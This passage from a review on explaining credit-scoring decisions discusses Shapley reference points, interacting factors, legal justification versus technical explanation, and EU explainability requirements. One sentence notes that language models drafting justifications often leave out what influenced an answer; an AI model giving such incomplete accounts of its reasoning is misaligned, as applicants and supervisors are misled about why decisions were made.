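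The law gives some guidance on which reference to use. A notice explains why the lender refused an application rather than approving it, so the comparison should be with the standard for approval. One suitable method in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. This also shows applicants what they lacked. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the reference should be an approved profile close to the threshold. The bank's procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, with every feature at the favourable 75th percentile.

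In the lending model, the approved applicants closest to the threshold score 0.2 and have a short credit history but neither of the other marks. If the lender uses them as the reference, the Shapley values for our refused applicant are 0.3 for low income, 0.3 for the missed payment and 0 for the short credit history. With the reference input (0, 0, 0), the short credit history gets 0.1, and a notice that had to list three reasons would include it. The recommended reference therefore excludes from the notice a feature that could not have changed the decision.

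The law gives less guidance on factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant with four weaknesses. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method splits the 4 points equally between the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the enquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the bank's figure for the applicant's use of credit were wrong, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

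Feature ablation, which ranks the factors by how much the score would improve if each one changed alone, wouldn't solve this. It ranks our refused applicant's short credit history first, whereas the Shapley method correctly identifies low income and the missed payment.

Dividing the effect avoids counting it twice, but it may hide the most useful correction. Regulation B doesn't specify which matters more or require a particular method. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a bank that ranks reasons by Shapley value needs to explain why this ranking serves applicants. For a single refusal, the bank could also test combinations of changes on the model before sending the notice, as in the lending model example, though their number grows quickly with the number of factors.

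### Whether technical explanations satisfy the law

Górski argues that technical explanations often produce a "regulatory fiction", in which a lender complies with the law on paper but the consumer learns nothing useful. He thinks the feature weights and formulas produced by explanation methods mostly serve developers. He points out that a judge has to explain a verdict with reasons that others can examine, but isn't expected to describe which neurons fired. A court that relies on an expert can't simply write that the expert decided the case, and a bank should not be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit agency's score.

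He therefore wants lenders to give a justification that states the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and connects them in an argument that both the applicant and a supervisor can follow. *An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) similarly argues that counterfactuals and related methods don't supply a legal justification.

Górski's evidence that people struggle with technical explanations comes mainly from lawyers. In one study he cites, lawyers were unsure what to make of texts in which a program had marked the fragments most relevant to its classification. In another, tax lawyers found such explanations unlike anything they normally worked with. Neither study shows how refused borrowers would react to a short letter about their income. Górski also counts counterfactuals among the technical methods, along with advice on how a person could reverse a decision, such as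 by cancelling credit cards. These are much closer to what he wants for consumers than a list of weights is, and the CJEU has accepted that a counterfactual may be sufficient.

A justification can be true and persuasive without being the reason for the decision, as in Miller's distinction between justifying and explaining. A lender might justify a refusal by a missed payment when its model had used the applicant's neighbourhood. To discourage this, the American notices must describe the factors the lender actually scored. Górski's proposal would be safer if every justification also had to pass a test against the model. He suggests that language models could write the justifications from the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to catch errors. Language models often leave out what influenced an answer, so the rules would need to check for missing reasons as well as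 false ones.

Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) worked out which technical properties explanations need under several areas of European and German law, including data protection and product liability. They concluded that each area requires different properties, and that existing methods do not fully meet the requirements, especially for correctness. An explanation that is good enough for a loan applicant may therefore not protect the lender in a liability dispute.

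*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) translates the AI Act's requirements into conditions on an explanation's faithfulness, robustness and complexity. A legal expert on the team interpreted the law, and the researchers marked each property as mandatory, desirable or unspecified. They then ranked explanation methods by how well they might comply. The ranking could help a lender rule out an unsuitable method, but the three properties describe only the method and its explanations. Article 86 requires explanations that are "clear and meaningful", and a lender can only find out whether its letters are clear by testing them with applicants.
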